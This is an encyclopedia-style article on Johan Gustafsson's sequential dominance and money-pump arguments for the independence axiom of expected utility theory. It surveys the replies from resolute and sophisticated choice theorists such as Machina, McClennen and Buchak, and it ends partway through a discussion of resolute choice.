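# Gustafsson's sequential dominance argument for the independence axiom

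## The independence axiom and the arguments for it before 2021

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, holds that a rational agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The theory follows from four conditions on preference, and the independence axiom is the one that most rival theories drop. Roughly, the axiom requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third gamble.

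Many people have preferences that violate the axiom, and since the 1950s economists and philosophers have argued over whether those people are irrational. The philosopher Johan E. Gustafsson thinks they are. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2020), which appeared in print in 2021, he argued that anyone who violates the axiom would have to act against their own preferences in some sequence of decisions. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he argued that such a person would pay for something they could have kept for free. Both arguments rework older ones by Howard Raiffa and Peter Hammond. Those older arguments had already started a dispute, which also matters for Gustafsson's, over whether a rational agent partway through a plan may let outcomes that are no longer possible influence her next choice.

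### Prospects and the four axioms

Gustafsson uses "final outcome" to mean a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. XpY stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may themselves be lotteries. Expected utility theory is the claim that one can assign a number u to each outcome so that the agent ranks prospects by the probability-weighted sum of their outcomes' u values.

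For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms together yield the theory:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
- Strong Independence: if X is preferred to Y, then XpZ is preferred to YpZ, for every prospect Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
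- Continuity: if X is preferred to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is preferred to Y, and Y is preferred to some other lottery between them.

Someone violates Continuity, the least familiar of these axioms, if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for the second bar. Weak Independence, a weaker form of the third axiom, requires only that someone who prefers X to Y does not prefer YpZ to XpZ. It is easier to defend than strong Independence but cannot replace it in the list.

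Gustafsson's book has an example that breaks both forms. Let A be $1 million for sure, B a one-in-two chance of $3 million, and C nothing. An agent prefers A to B, because she does not want to risk going home with nothing. Now let p be 2/3. ApC is a two-in-three chance of $1 million and BpC is a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Here she prefers BpC, since she risks getting nothing either way and may as well go for the larger prize. If a utility function fitted her first preference, then

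u($1M) > ½ u($3M) + ½ u($0),

and multiplying both sides by 2/3 and adding ⅓ u($0) gives

⅔ u($1M) + ⅓ u($0) > ⅓ u($3M) + ⅔ u($0).

The left side of the second line is the expected utility of ApC, and the right side is that of BpC. So any utility function that puts A above B also puts ApC above BpC. Since she prefers A to B but BpC to ApC, no utility function can represent her preferences by expected utility.

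Neither of her preferences seems mistaken on its own, so defenders of the axiom looked for a situation in which the two conflict.

### Choosing in a decision tree

Decision trees represent such situations. In the diagram, squares mark choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and circles mark chance nodes, where the branch is determined by chance. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent can still reach. Each plan has a prospect, which is the probability of each final outcome if the agent carries out the plan.

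In 1976 the economist Hammond gave a simple decision tree that involves no chance. Lotito retells it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a review of this literature. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has started, he will prefer to go on.

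What he does depends on how he makes choices in the tree. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one he would ever make. A naive agent picks the best plan and sets out on it without asking whether he will later depart from it. (Older writers often use "myopic" for both.) Here, the naive agent plans to stop in time, starts, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated agent works backward from the end of the tree, predicting what he would choose and rejecting every plan he predicts he would abandon. He predicts that he would not stop after starting, so he compares addiction with abstinence and never starts. A resolute agent plans to start and then stop, and he stops because that was the plan, although he would not have stopped without it.

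The agent with the million-dollar preferences gets into the same trouble as the addict, even though her tastes, unlike the addict's, stay fixed. Suppose that with probability 2/3 she reaches a node where she chooses between A and B, and otherwise she gets C. Before the chance event is resolved, the plan of choosing A has the prospect ApC and the plan of choosing B has the prospect BpC, so she prefers the plan of choosing B. If she reaches the node, the risk of C has passed, and she prefers A to B.

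### Raiffa's urn and Hammond's axioms

Raiffa, a decision theorist, first used reasoning of this kind in 1961 and returned to it in 1968; Lotito also traces the idea to Harry Markowitz in 1959. In the 1968 version, as Lotito presents it, an agent draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If she draws an orange ball, she gets a prize Q. If she draws a white one, she may choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. At 8:55 she must announce what she would choose if she drew a white ball, at 9:00 she draws a white ball, and at 9:05 she makes her choice.

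Raiffa asked the reader whether, given a white ball, the choice at 9:05 should depend on what Q would have been, and whether the announcement at 8:55 should differ from the choice at 9:05. Most people are inclined to answer no to both. But then the announcement cannot depend on Q either, and this conflicts with a very common pattern of preference. If Q is $1 million, the announcement is a choice between $1 million for certain and a prospect with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most people take the certainty. If Q is nothing, the choice is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and most people take the second. This pattern is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Anyone with these preferences has to answer yes to one of Raiffa's questions.

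The urn example shows a conflict, but not that the agent is worse off because of it. Gustafsson notes that she does not pay for something she could have kept for free in either of Raiffa's cases, and that the 1961 case does not even lead her to a dominated prospect, meaning one that is worse, outcome by outcome, than an available alternative. Raiffa also did not argue at length for the two negative answers, but relied on the reader to give them.

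Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned those answers into axioms. He assumed that acts are valued by their consequences, which he called "an almost unquestioned hypothesis of modern normative decision theory" in his opening (quoted in Levi (2012), *Consequentialism and sequential choice*). He began with a rule of behaviour rather than with preferences. The rule names one or more acceptable moves at every choice node of every logically possible finite tree, and Hammond asked what form it must take if it meets two conditions. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument compactly.

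One condition is that the agent judge each node only by what remains possible from there. The rule must prescribe the same moves at a node whether the node is a late stage of a large tree or the start of a small one. Hammond found this "almost tautological", since an agent at a node faces only what lies beyond it.

The other condition requires the agent to end up choosing the same prospects in any two trees that make the same prospects available, whatever the shape of the trees. Every tree has a flat counterpart in which she makes a single choice among whole plans at the outset. So an agent who meets the condition and works through the original tree move by move ends up with a prospect she would have chosen if she could have settled the whole plan at once.

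Independence then follows. Take any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1. In the first tree, the agent has a probability p of facing a choice between A and B, and otherwise gets C. In the second, she chooses outright between ApC and BpC. Both trees make the same two prospects available, so by the follow-through condition she must choose the same one in each. By the node-by-node condition, she chooses between A and B in the first tree as she would if offered that choice on its own. Hence she chooses A over B if and only if she chooses ApC over BpC. The agent with the million-dollar preferences cannot satisfy both conditions, because her preferences lead her to ApC in the first tree and BpC in the second.

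Besides Independence, Hammond's conditions imply that behaviour reveals a complete and transitive ordering of prospects. They do not imply Continuity. Hammond showed this with an agent who cares first about raising the probability of one outcome and considers a second outcome only to break ties. This agent satisfies every condition but has no utility function, so Hammond added a separate requirement that behaviour not jump as probabilities vary.

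The derivation is valid, but its assumptions are open to doubt. It secures completeness suspiciously easily. The rule has to specify at least one move at every node, so an agent who cannot rank two options and would accept either counts as indifferent between them. Hammond also granted that his consequentialism becomes a tautology if enough things count as consequences. If an earlier resolution matters to the agent, he wrote, then whether she honours it belongs in the description of what happens. But "A, after resolving to choose B" is then a different outcome from A, and the simple tree no longer counts against her. The argument therefore has force only if something limits how finely she may distinguish outcomes.

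### Machina, McClennen and Rabinowicz

Someone with the million-dollar preferences can respond in three ways, which Lotito classifies by the assumption each one rejects. To do so, she states separately an assumption that Hammond's formulation includes in the follow-through condition, namely that a tree is equivalent to a single choice among the prospects of its plans.

| Way of choosing | What the agent does at the node | Resulting prospect | What she gives up |
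|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Chooses A, having planned on B | ApC | Following through on her plan |
| Sophisticated | Chooses A, as she predicted | ApC | Treating the tree as equivalent to a single choice between ApC and BpC |
| Resolute | Chooses B, as planned | BpC | Judging the node only by what remains possible |

The economist Mark Machina defended the resolute agent in 1989. He called the node-by-node condition "consequentialism", a word Hammond had used for the other condition, and objected that it begs the question. People who violate Independence already hold that what might happen on one branch can affect how much they value another, so requiring them to ignore the other branches once chance has moved imposes the separability they reject.

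On Machina's account, a risk the agent has already borne can still matter to her later choices. At the node she therefore considers the whole original distribution. She compares ApC with BpC, treating the chance of C as borne, and chooses B as she planned, so she is consistent. But she takes a coin flip for $3 million over a certain $1 million because of a one-in-three chance of nothing that did not come about, though she would take the million if offered the same choice without that history. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this is a sensible response to her history or a mistake. Machina showed that violating Independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent, but his formal apparatus does not settle this question.

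In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) reached a similar position by breaking Hammond's argument into several conditions. These included dynamic consistency (the agent carries out the plans she adopts) and separability (she chooses at a node as she would if the rest of the tree had never existed). He showed that ordering and Independence follow from the conditions, then rejected separability on practical grounds. Viewed from the start of the tree, the resolute agent gets BpC and the sophisticated agent gets ApC, and both prefer BpC. If rational choice is meant to serve the agent's own preferences, it seems odd to insist on the method that serves them worse.

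Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's as the same kind of agent, formalized differently. The two agents make the same choices, but for different reasons.

 

At the node, Machina's agent prefers B because her preference takes into account the risk she has borne. On Lotito's reading, McClennen's agent may prefer A at that point but still choose B because she resolved to. This choice is harder to defend than that of Machina's agent because it goes against her preference at the time.

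In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) denied that an agent has to choose between foresight and resoluteness. He argued that sophisticated and resolute choice conflict only because each comes with an unnecessary assumption. The sophisticated agent assumes separability, so her later preferences can never adapt to a plan she has adopted. The resolute agent assumes that a decision tree reduces to a single choice among plans. Rabinowicz's "wise" agent makes neither assumption. Her preferences may adjust to her plan, but she need not take for granted that they will, and she can use foresight about her later choices. Defenders of Independence therefore still have to argue for separability. Showing that rational agents look ahead is not enough, because an agent can foresee that she will stick to her plan.

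### Steele's alternative to Hammond

The sophisticated agent never breaks a plan, because she adopts only plans she expects to keep. Hammond can fault her for behaving differently in two trees with the same available prospects, but she may reply that the trees differ in what she can get herself to do. A defender of the axiom would answer her better by showing that her choices lead to a loss.

Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, took that route. She criticised Hammond's consequentialist argument and then built a related one, modelled on the diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss. She thought her argument achieved Hammond's aims better than his did. Gustafsson credits her and Hammond for the tree behind his money pump against violations of weak Independence. He also cites her in reply to the objection that the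 agent cannot bind her later self to the better course. The reply is that the structure of the agent's own preferences prevents this, and that structure is the target of the argument.

Steele recognised that some philosophers see nothing especially irrational in a sure loss of this kind. In response, she turned to a 1988 argument by Teddy Seidenfeld, which treats theories that relax Independence differently from theories that relax the ordering of prospects. She took the critical issue in this argument to be how to model a future choice between branches by an agent who is indifferent between them. She then considered how one might still resist Seidenfeld's conclusions.

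## The 2021 paper: preferences that force a choice against themselves

To defend weak Independence, Gustafsson describes a tree in which an agent who violates the axiom acts against one of her own preferences whatever she does. He argues that preferences with this effect are irrational, so he does not need a tree in which the agent suffers a loss, which is what Steele looked for.

### Weak Independence from two principles

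The argument rests on two principles. The Principle of Prospect Guidance is that an agent never follows a plan if she prefers the prospect of another available plan. It applies at the node where she stands and at every node she can still reach. Gustafsson thinks anyone who broke it would freely act against her own interests. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability is that rational preferences do not force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in any possible situation.

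The paper's Case 2 is the tree that the agent with the million-dollar preferences faced before. With probability 2/3 she chooses between A ($1 million for sure) and B (a one-in-two chance of $3 million), and otherwise she gets C, which is nothing. She has two plans, and her ranking of them changes once the risk of C has passed:

| Plan | Prospect at the chance node | Prospect at the choice node |
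|---|---|---|
| Take A | 2/3 chance of $1M | $1M for certain |
| Take B | 1/3 chance of $3M | 1/2 chance of $3M |
| Preferred plan | Take B | Take A |

Her only plans are to take A and to take B, and Prospect Guidance forbids her to follow either. At the chance node she prefers the prospect of taking B, so she may not follow the plan of taking A. To follow the plan of taking B, she would have to choose B at the choice node, but A is also available there and she prefers it, so she may not choose B.

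On Gustafsson's definition, whether an agent follows a plan depends on what she would choose at each node if she reached it. So this agent violates Prospect Guidance even if she gets C by chance and never makes a choice, because she would have chosen either A or B, and the principle rules out both.

Preferential Invulnerability therefore implies that her preferences are irrational. Every violation of weak Independence has the same form as hers, so the same tree can be used against all of them. The argument does not assume that preferences are complete or transitive, and the agent does not pay anyone.

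One might object that nobody chooses between plans at a chance node. Gustafsson replies that plans concern upcoming choices as well as present ones. He also offers to add a choice at the start, between entering the tree and taking ApC outright. The agent would still end up with ApC, although she could have had BpC by entering the tree and taking B.

### How an agent can resist

A resolute agent takes B, as she planned. She satisfies Prospect Guidance at the chance node and breaks it at the choice node, where she prefers A. She replies that the principle is wrong about the choice node. It compares only the prospects of plans still available there, so it already contains the separability that Machina and McClennen rejected, and Case 2 gives them no new reason to accept it.

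A sophisticated agent takes A, as she predicted, and denies that the plan of taking B was available to her. If she is right, the plan of taking A was the only one available at the chance node, and she never violated Prospect Guidance.

Gustafsson counts a plan as available at a node if the agent can intentionally follow it from there. To follow a plan intentionally, she must be disposed to make every choice it prescribes at the nodes she could reach. At each of those nodes, she must also have or form the intention to make the plan's remaining choices. On this definition, her prediction that she will not take B does not by itself make the plan unavailable. She only has to be able to take B intentionally, and the only obstacle is her own preferences.

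Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends the sophisticated agent's denial that the better plan is available. She was answering the philosopher Briggs, who had argued that a plan can be available even if it is not available at any single time, because the agent can perform each step when its time comes. Buchak replies that sophisticated choice makes most sense if an agent is a series of selves, each of which can influence the later ones but cannot choose for them. Two people who each do the best they can, given what the other will do, may bring about a result that both like less than some alternative, and on the standard view neither is irrational. Buchak thinks the same holds for two stages of one person. If the agent is instead a single chooser who lasts through time and can settle on whole plans, Buchak thinks the agent should be resolute. She sees no reason to combine sophisticated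 choice with the claim that the better plan is available.

Prospect Guidance combines them by treating whole plans as options at the chance node and then requiring the agent to follow her current preference at the choice node. Gustafsson therefore needs an account of agency on which both are right. The 2021 paper defines availability but does not argue at length against resoluteness, which he takes up in his 2022 book.

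Someone might also accept everything about Case 2 but think it doesn't matter, because an agent with the million-dollar preferences may never face such a tree and so may never be forced by her preferences to do anything irrational. Preferential Invulnerability rules out this reply because it covers all possible situations, however unlikely. In the book, Gustafsson explains the underlying idea as the absence of rational luck. If two people have the same preferences and only one happens to face the tree, it would be odd to call only that person irrational. The conclusion is about whether the preferences are rational, and it leaves open whether they are likely to make anyone worse off.

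Defenders of Allais preferences are in a weak position to object to far-fetched examples. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, grants that almost no one ever faces the Allais choice. She uses it because people's reactions to it reveal something about decision-making that she thinks expected utility theory misses.

Preferential Invulnerability may need a limit. Suppose an agent can have any one of infinitely many sums of money, each larger than the last. Whichever she takes, she prefers another, so preferring more money to less is enough to make her violate Prospect Guidance. Gustafsson suggests restricting the principles to situations with finitely many alternatives. A critic could ask why a forced violation counts against the principles here but against the agent's preferences in Case 2. One good answer is that, in a finite tree, an agent who maximizes expected utility always has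 some plan that Prospect Guidance permits, whereas the agent in Case 2 has none because she violates Independence.

### The Allais gambles and the Ellsberg urn

The best-known objection to the independence axiom is the Allais paradox, the pattern of preference behind Raiffa's urn. Its four gambles pay as follows:

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
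| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

People with Allais preferences prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. On Buchak's account, they choose Gamble 1 because its much higher minimum outweighs everything else. Gambles 3 and 4 have the same minimum and almost the same chance of a prize, so they may as well try for the larger prize. She reports that in an early study by MacCrimmon (1968), about 40 percent of subjects made these choices. When he showed the subjects written arguments for both patterns, 80 percent found the Allais reasoning more logical, though this fell to 50 percent in a second experiment that described the options in more qualitative terms.

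The 89 percent column is the same within each pair of gambles. If it doesn't affect the choice between Gambles 1 and 2, it shouldn't affect the choice between Gambles 3 and 4. Allais preferences violate a condition that Gustafsson calls Independence for Constant Prospects and renames Independence for Constant Outcomes in the 2022 book. Under this condition, if XpU is preferred to YpU, then YpV is not preferred to XpV. Here X is $1 million, Y is a 10/11 chance of $5 million, U is $1 million, V is nothing, and p is 11 percent.

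Allais preferences do not by themselves violate weak Independence, because they leave open how the agent ranks X and Y on their own. If she prefers either one to the other, then one of her two Allais preferences reverses that ranking, and Case 2 applies to her. If she is indifferent, Case 2 does not apply, so Gustafsson uses a larger tree, Case 1, which generalizes Raiffa's 1968 argument.

For this tree he assumes Continuity of Strict Preference. If an agent prefers one prospect to another, she prefers it by some margin, so she would still prefer it if every one of its outcomes became slightly worse. Suppose that a cost of $1,000 is small enough to leave both Allais preferences in place. A fair coin then decides which of two choices the agent faces:

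| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Choice node 1 | Gamble 1, less $1,000 | Gamble 2 |
| Choice node 2 | Gamble 4, less $1,000 | Gamble 3 |

She prefers going up at both nodes, so Prospect Guidance forbids her to go down at either. Now compare the two plans before the coin toss. If she would go down at both nodes, she has half the chances in Gamble 2 plus half the chances in Gamble 3:

- $5 million: half of 10%, which is 5%
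- $1 million: half of 89% plus half of 11%, which is 50%
- Nothing: half of 1% plus half of 89%, which is 45%

If she would go up at both nodes, she has half the chances in Gamble 1 plus half the chances in Gamble 4. This again gives a 5 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, but with every result $1,000 lower. So the plan she will follow has the same odds as the plan she rejects, but leaves her $1,000 poorer in each matched outcome.

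Gustafsson uses the Weak Principle of Equiprobable Dominance to conclude that she prefers the plan of going down. Under this principle, one prospect is preferred to another if their final outcomes can be paired off so that the outcomes in each pair are equally likely and the first prospect has the preferred outcome in every pair. So Prospect Guidance forbids her, at the initial chance node, to follow the plan of going up at both nodes. But it has already forbidden her to go down at either one. Gustafsson adds in a note that the tree is also a money pump when the cost is money, as it is here.

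A cautious agent has no reason to reject this dominance principle, since every bad outcome of the better prospect is matched by an equally likely but worse outcome of the other. The principle also does not beg the question, because neither Allais preference violates it on its own. Even Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle, and the structure of her theory explains why.

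In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarizes, the value of a gamble starts from the utility of its worst outcome. One then adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and r represents the agent's attitude to risk. In one of her illustrations, r(p) = p², and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The Allais gambles then have these values:

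- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: 0.11² = 0.0121
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

These values yield both Allais preferences. In Case 1, the plan of going down at both nodes has a value of 0.55² + 0.05² = 0.305, and the plan of going up has a slightly lower value because of the cost. So before the coin toss, an agent with these utilities and this attitude to risk prefers the plan she would abandon after the toss.

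One gamble stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) explains why Buchak's theory always favours the dominating gamble. The function r is strictly increasing, so every possible outcome has a positive weight, and improving any outcome without changing the rest makes the gamble better. Buchak's motive is that a better possible result always gives some reason to choose a gamble, even if its weight need not be proportional to its probability. Since equiprobable dominance is a special case of stochastic dominance, she cannot avoid Case 1 by rejecting equiprobable dominance.

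The preferences in Daniel Ellsberg's paradox violate the same independence condition. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black, but prefer a bet that pays $100 on black or yellow to one that pays $100 on red or yellow. Both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, which is nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second.

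Case 1 works without a probability for yellow, which these people do not have. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on black or yellow if it lands tails. Whatever colour she draws, there is a one-in-two chance that she bet on it, so she has an even chance of $100 regardless of what is in the urn. The same is true if she bets on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails. Yet someone with Ellsberg preferences would pay a little after the toss, whichever way it landed, to have the bet from the first plan instead of the bet from the second.

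Gustafsson concludes that Allais and Ellsberg preferences are irrational, so they cannot serve as counterexamples to Independence. Defenders of these preferences can still give the same two replies as in Case 2. Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when a plan that dominates it is available, but she disputes whether a sophisticated agent has such a plan available. The other reply is that a resolute agent would carry out the better plan. *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences. It also rejects Buchak's alternative, because someone who is indifferent between two options should be indifferent to randomizing between them.

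### From weak to strong Independence

Even if both arguments succeed, they do not establish expected utility theory. Gustafsson proves this by inventing a rival, Cancelling Utility Theory, which divides final outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. The probability of a cancelling outcome offsets an equal probability of a good one, though a cancelling outcome is not bad in itself. The value of a prospect is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling outcome, or zero if that difference is negative.

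A good outcome for certain has value 1 and a neutral outcome for certain has value 0, so an agent who follows this theory prefers the good one. If each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, the first mixture has value 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For the second, the difference is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which the theory raises to 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two mixtures, which violates strong Independence.

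She never reverses a preference, however. Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect shrinks the difference between them and moves both up or down by the same amount. The floor at zero may then remove what is left of the difference, but it cannot reverse it. So Cancelling Utility Theory satisfies weak Independence, and it satisfies Independence for Constant Outcomes for a similar reason. It also satisfies Completeness and Transitivity, because it ranks prospects by a single number, and Continuity, because that number varies continuously with the probabilities. Though implausible, the theory shows that neither of the weaker independence conditions can replace strong Independence in the list of axioms.

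To reach strong Independence, Gustafsson has to rule out two more kinds of agent who prefer A to B. One is indifferent between ApC and BpC, and the other has a preferential gap between them. Completeness rules out the gap. He rules out the indifferent agent by using souring to turn her indifference into a reversal.

Suppose that she prefers $1 million to the one-in-two chance of $3 million, but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. The argument then runs as follows:

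1. By Continuity of Strict Preference, some slightly smaller sum, say $999,000, is still better in her eyes than B. Call it A−.
2. She prefers ApC to A−pC, since a two-in-three chance of $1 million is better than the same chance of $999,000.
3. She is indifferent between BpC and ApC, so by Transitivity she also prefers BpC to A−pC.
4. She therefore prefers A− to B, but BpC to A−pC. This violates weak Independence, and Case 2 applies to her with A− in place of A.

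Step 2 relies on the Strong Principle of Equiprobable Dominance, under which a prospect is better if its outcome is at least as good in each pair and better in at least one. Cancelling Utility Theory violates this principle because it treats the two mixtures in the example as equally good, although one has a good outcome where the other has a neutral one.

When A and B are final outcomes, strong dominance already amounts to strong Independence. The souring argument extends this result to cases where A or B is a gamble and neither is better outcome by outcome. These are the cases in which people disagree about risk, and in them the argument still depends on Case 2 and therefore on Prospect Guidance.

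The full argument for strong Independence adds Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity of Strict Preference and strong dominance to the two original principles. These six premises also support the biconditional version of the axiom, which says that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, never changes how the agent ranks them. Gustafsson calls these assumptions notably stronger than those behind weak Independence, and in the 2021 paper he doubts that sequential dominance arguments can establish Completeness.

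## The 2022 book: money pumps and the replies to agents who plan

Both resolute and sophisticated agents could escape the argument in the 2021 paper. In the book, Gustafsson drops Prospect Guidance and builds a tree in which the agent with the million-dollar preferences pays for something she already had. She pays because she correctly predicts her own later choices. He then argues at length that resoluteness would not protect her either.

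### The Independence Money Pump

Suppose the agent already holds BpC, the one-in-three chance of $3 million. An exploiter will make her up to two offers, and she knows about both from the start. First, she can pay him $100 to keep her lottery and receive no second offer. If she refuses, she gets B, the coin flip for $3 million, with probability 2/3, and otherwise C, which is nothing. If she gets B, he offers to swap it for A, the certain $1 million, at no charge.

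Her three plans pay as follows in three equally likely states:

| | She would hold B and win | She would hold B and lose | She would get C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 at once | $2,999,900 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Refuse, then swap B for A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Refuse both offers | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

She works backward. If she refuses to pay and ends up with B, she will swap it for A, because she prefers the certain million. So refusing to pay amounts to choosing ApC. She prefers BpC to ApC, and she still does after paying the $100 fee if it is small enough. So she pays, and in every state she ends up $100 poorer than if she had turned down both offers.

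As in the 2021 paper, Gustafsson assumes that some fee is always small enough. The fee, which need not be money, leaves the agent with a souring of her lottery, a version that is certainly worse in one respect she cares about.

The book's main premise is the Principle of Unexploitability. It applies to an agent who knows what decision problem she faces and has an available plan of walking away from all of an exploiter's offers. If she prefers what she would get by walking away to a souring of it, she does not follow another available plan whose prospect is that souring. Here backward induction requires her to pay the $100 and Unexploitability forbids it, so by Preferential Invulnerability her preferences are irrational. The same tree can be used against every violation of weak Independence, and the step to strong Independence needs the same kinds of extra assumption as in the 2021 paper.

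Unexploitability demands less than Prospect Guidance, which faced a problem with infinitely many options. Suppose an agent is offered an endless series of trades, each bringing her more money. She may stop whenever she likes and keep what she has, but if she accepts every trade, she must return it all and pay something extra. Wherever she stops, she forgoes more money, but she avoids being exploited. If rationality required her to accept every trade, she would foresee the loss and turn down the first one, so rationality cannot require it. Gustafsson concludes that knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is a sign of irrationality, but merely forgoing a sure benefit is not.

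The prediction that she will swap B for A rests on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational status of the options at a node depends only on what she can still reach from there. Unlike the 2021 paper, the book states this assumption separately, so critics can see what they have to deny.

Backward induction usually assumes that the agent would choose rationally at every node, even at nodes she could reach only by first choosing irrationally. This is a well-known weakness, since it is hard to see why she should expect to choose rationally after she has already failed to. Gustafsson avoids it by using trees in which backward induction recommends a choice that ends the decision problem, as paying the $100 does.

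This helps because the argument no longer relies on what the agent would do after a mistake. If refusing to pay were not irrational, she could come to hold B without having made a mistake, so she would still be rational at that point and would take A. At the outset, she would also expect to do so. Refusing to pay would then mean choosing ApC over something she prefers, which is irrational and contradicts the assumption.

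### The pump for Allais preferences

The Constant-Outcomes Money Pump has a similar design. The agent will get Allais Gamble 3 if a fair coin lands heads and Gamble 2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, she may pay $1,000 to keep this arrangement. If she refuses, then after the toss she may pay $2,000 to swap Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 for Gamble 1. If her Allais preferences are strong enough to outweigh the $2,000 fee, she will make whichever swap she is offered. Before the toss, the plan of swapping either way has the same odds of each prize as the original arrangement but leaves her $2,000 poorer, so she pays $1,000 to prevent the swaps.

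In 2021 Gustafsson called his tree for Allais preferences a money pump if the cost was money. He retracts this in a note in the book. In the older tree, the plan the agent follows and the plan she rejects have matching odds, but the matching prizes can come in different states. She might win $5 million less the fee in a state where the rejected plan would have given her $1 million. In the new tree, she ends up $1,000 poorer in every state.

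### Whether she could have kept her lottery

A sophisticated agent may say that paying was the best she could do, because she could not make her later self keep B. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational given her preferences, but he is criticising the preferences themselves.

Briggs had used a similar case against Buchak's theory in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), with information in place of a trade. The agent, Rhoda, has Buchak's risk function r(p) = p². Briggs, in *Risk*, a set of lecture slides, supplies payoffs for a lottery with a hundred tickets:

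| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| L2 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

If the payoffs are utilities, Rhoda values L1 at 1,000 and L2 at 990.1, so she prefers L1. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ticket is numbered 11 or lower, and to add 1 to whatever she wins. If she learned that the number was 11 or lower, she would value L2 with the bonus at about 1,654 and L1 with the bonus at only 1,001, so she would take L2. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing L2 with the bonus, which she values beforehand at 991.1. So she declines the offer and takes 1,000, although she could have had 1,001 for certain by accepting it and then choosing L1.

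Buchak replies that there is no single time at which Rhoda can choose the better plan, and she would say the same about Case 2. But she concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and thinks it irrational to end up with such a dominated result has to reject her theory.

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a similar defence and, like Buchak, compares the stages of one agent to separate people. Gustafsson replies that the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do better by defecting but would both do better by cooperating, have different preferences. Since the stages of one agent in a money pump share the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, one would expect them to coordinate.

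This reply is weaker than it looks. The agent with the million-dollar preferences ranks prospects the same way at each stage, but she first wants to keep B and later wants to swap it, because a chance event has been resolved in between.

Gustafsson also stipulates, in describing each tree, that all its plans are available. If Buchak is right about sophisticated agents, she can reply that no such agent could face such a tree, and Preferential Invulnerability covers only possible situations. So the disagreement is about what an agent can do at a time. Gustafsson's definition, on which a plan is available as long as the agent could intentionally carry out the whole of it, seems closer to how people ordinarily think of their own plans. Someone who predicts that she will eat the last biscuit would not usually say that she couldn't leave it.

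In 2020 the philosopher Johanna Thoma raised a different worry about combining backward induction with Hammond's requirement that an agent choose in a tree as she would choose among whole plans. Backward induction makes sense if the agent's end at each moment is to get the prospect she then most prefers. Hammond's requirement makes sense if her preferences over the prospects open at the start define her ends. Neither standard supports both backward induction and Hammond's requirement. If she adopts both standards, they conflict once she holds B, because one requires her to swap it and the other requires her to keep it.

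Gustafsson replies that money-pump arguments are meant to reveal exactly this conflict. The two standards never conflict for an agent who maximizes expected utility, so Gustafsson sees no problem in accepting both. His principle is also weaker than Hammond's. Some agents can satisfy both standards, but it doesn't follow that all agents must. A sophisticated agent who accepts only the first standard, or a resolute one who accepts only the second, still needs a reason to accept the other.

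### Four ways to stick to a plan

A resolute agent refuses to pay the $100 and keeps B if she comes to hold it, so she loses nothing to the exploiter. Gustafsson thinks this looks plausible only until someone explains how she does it, and he finds six explanations in the literature. One is that she follows her plan unless she prefers not to, which does not help here because she does prefer A.

She might act against her preference, keeping B because that was the plan even though she would rather have A. Gustafsson finds this irrational. The final outcomes are supposed to describe everything she cares about, so if she prefers A all things considered, she has no other reason that could justify keeping B.

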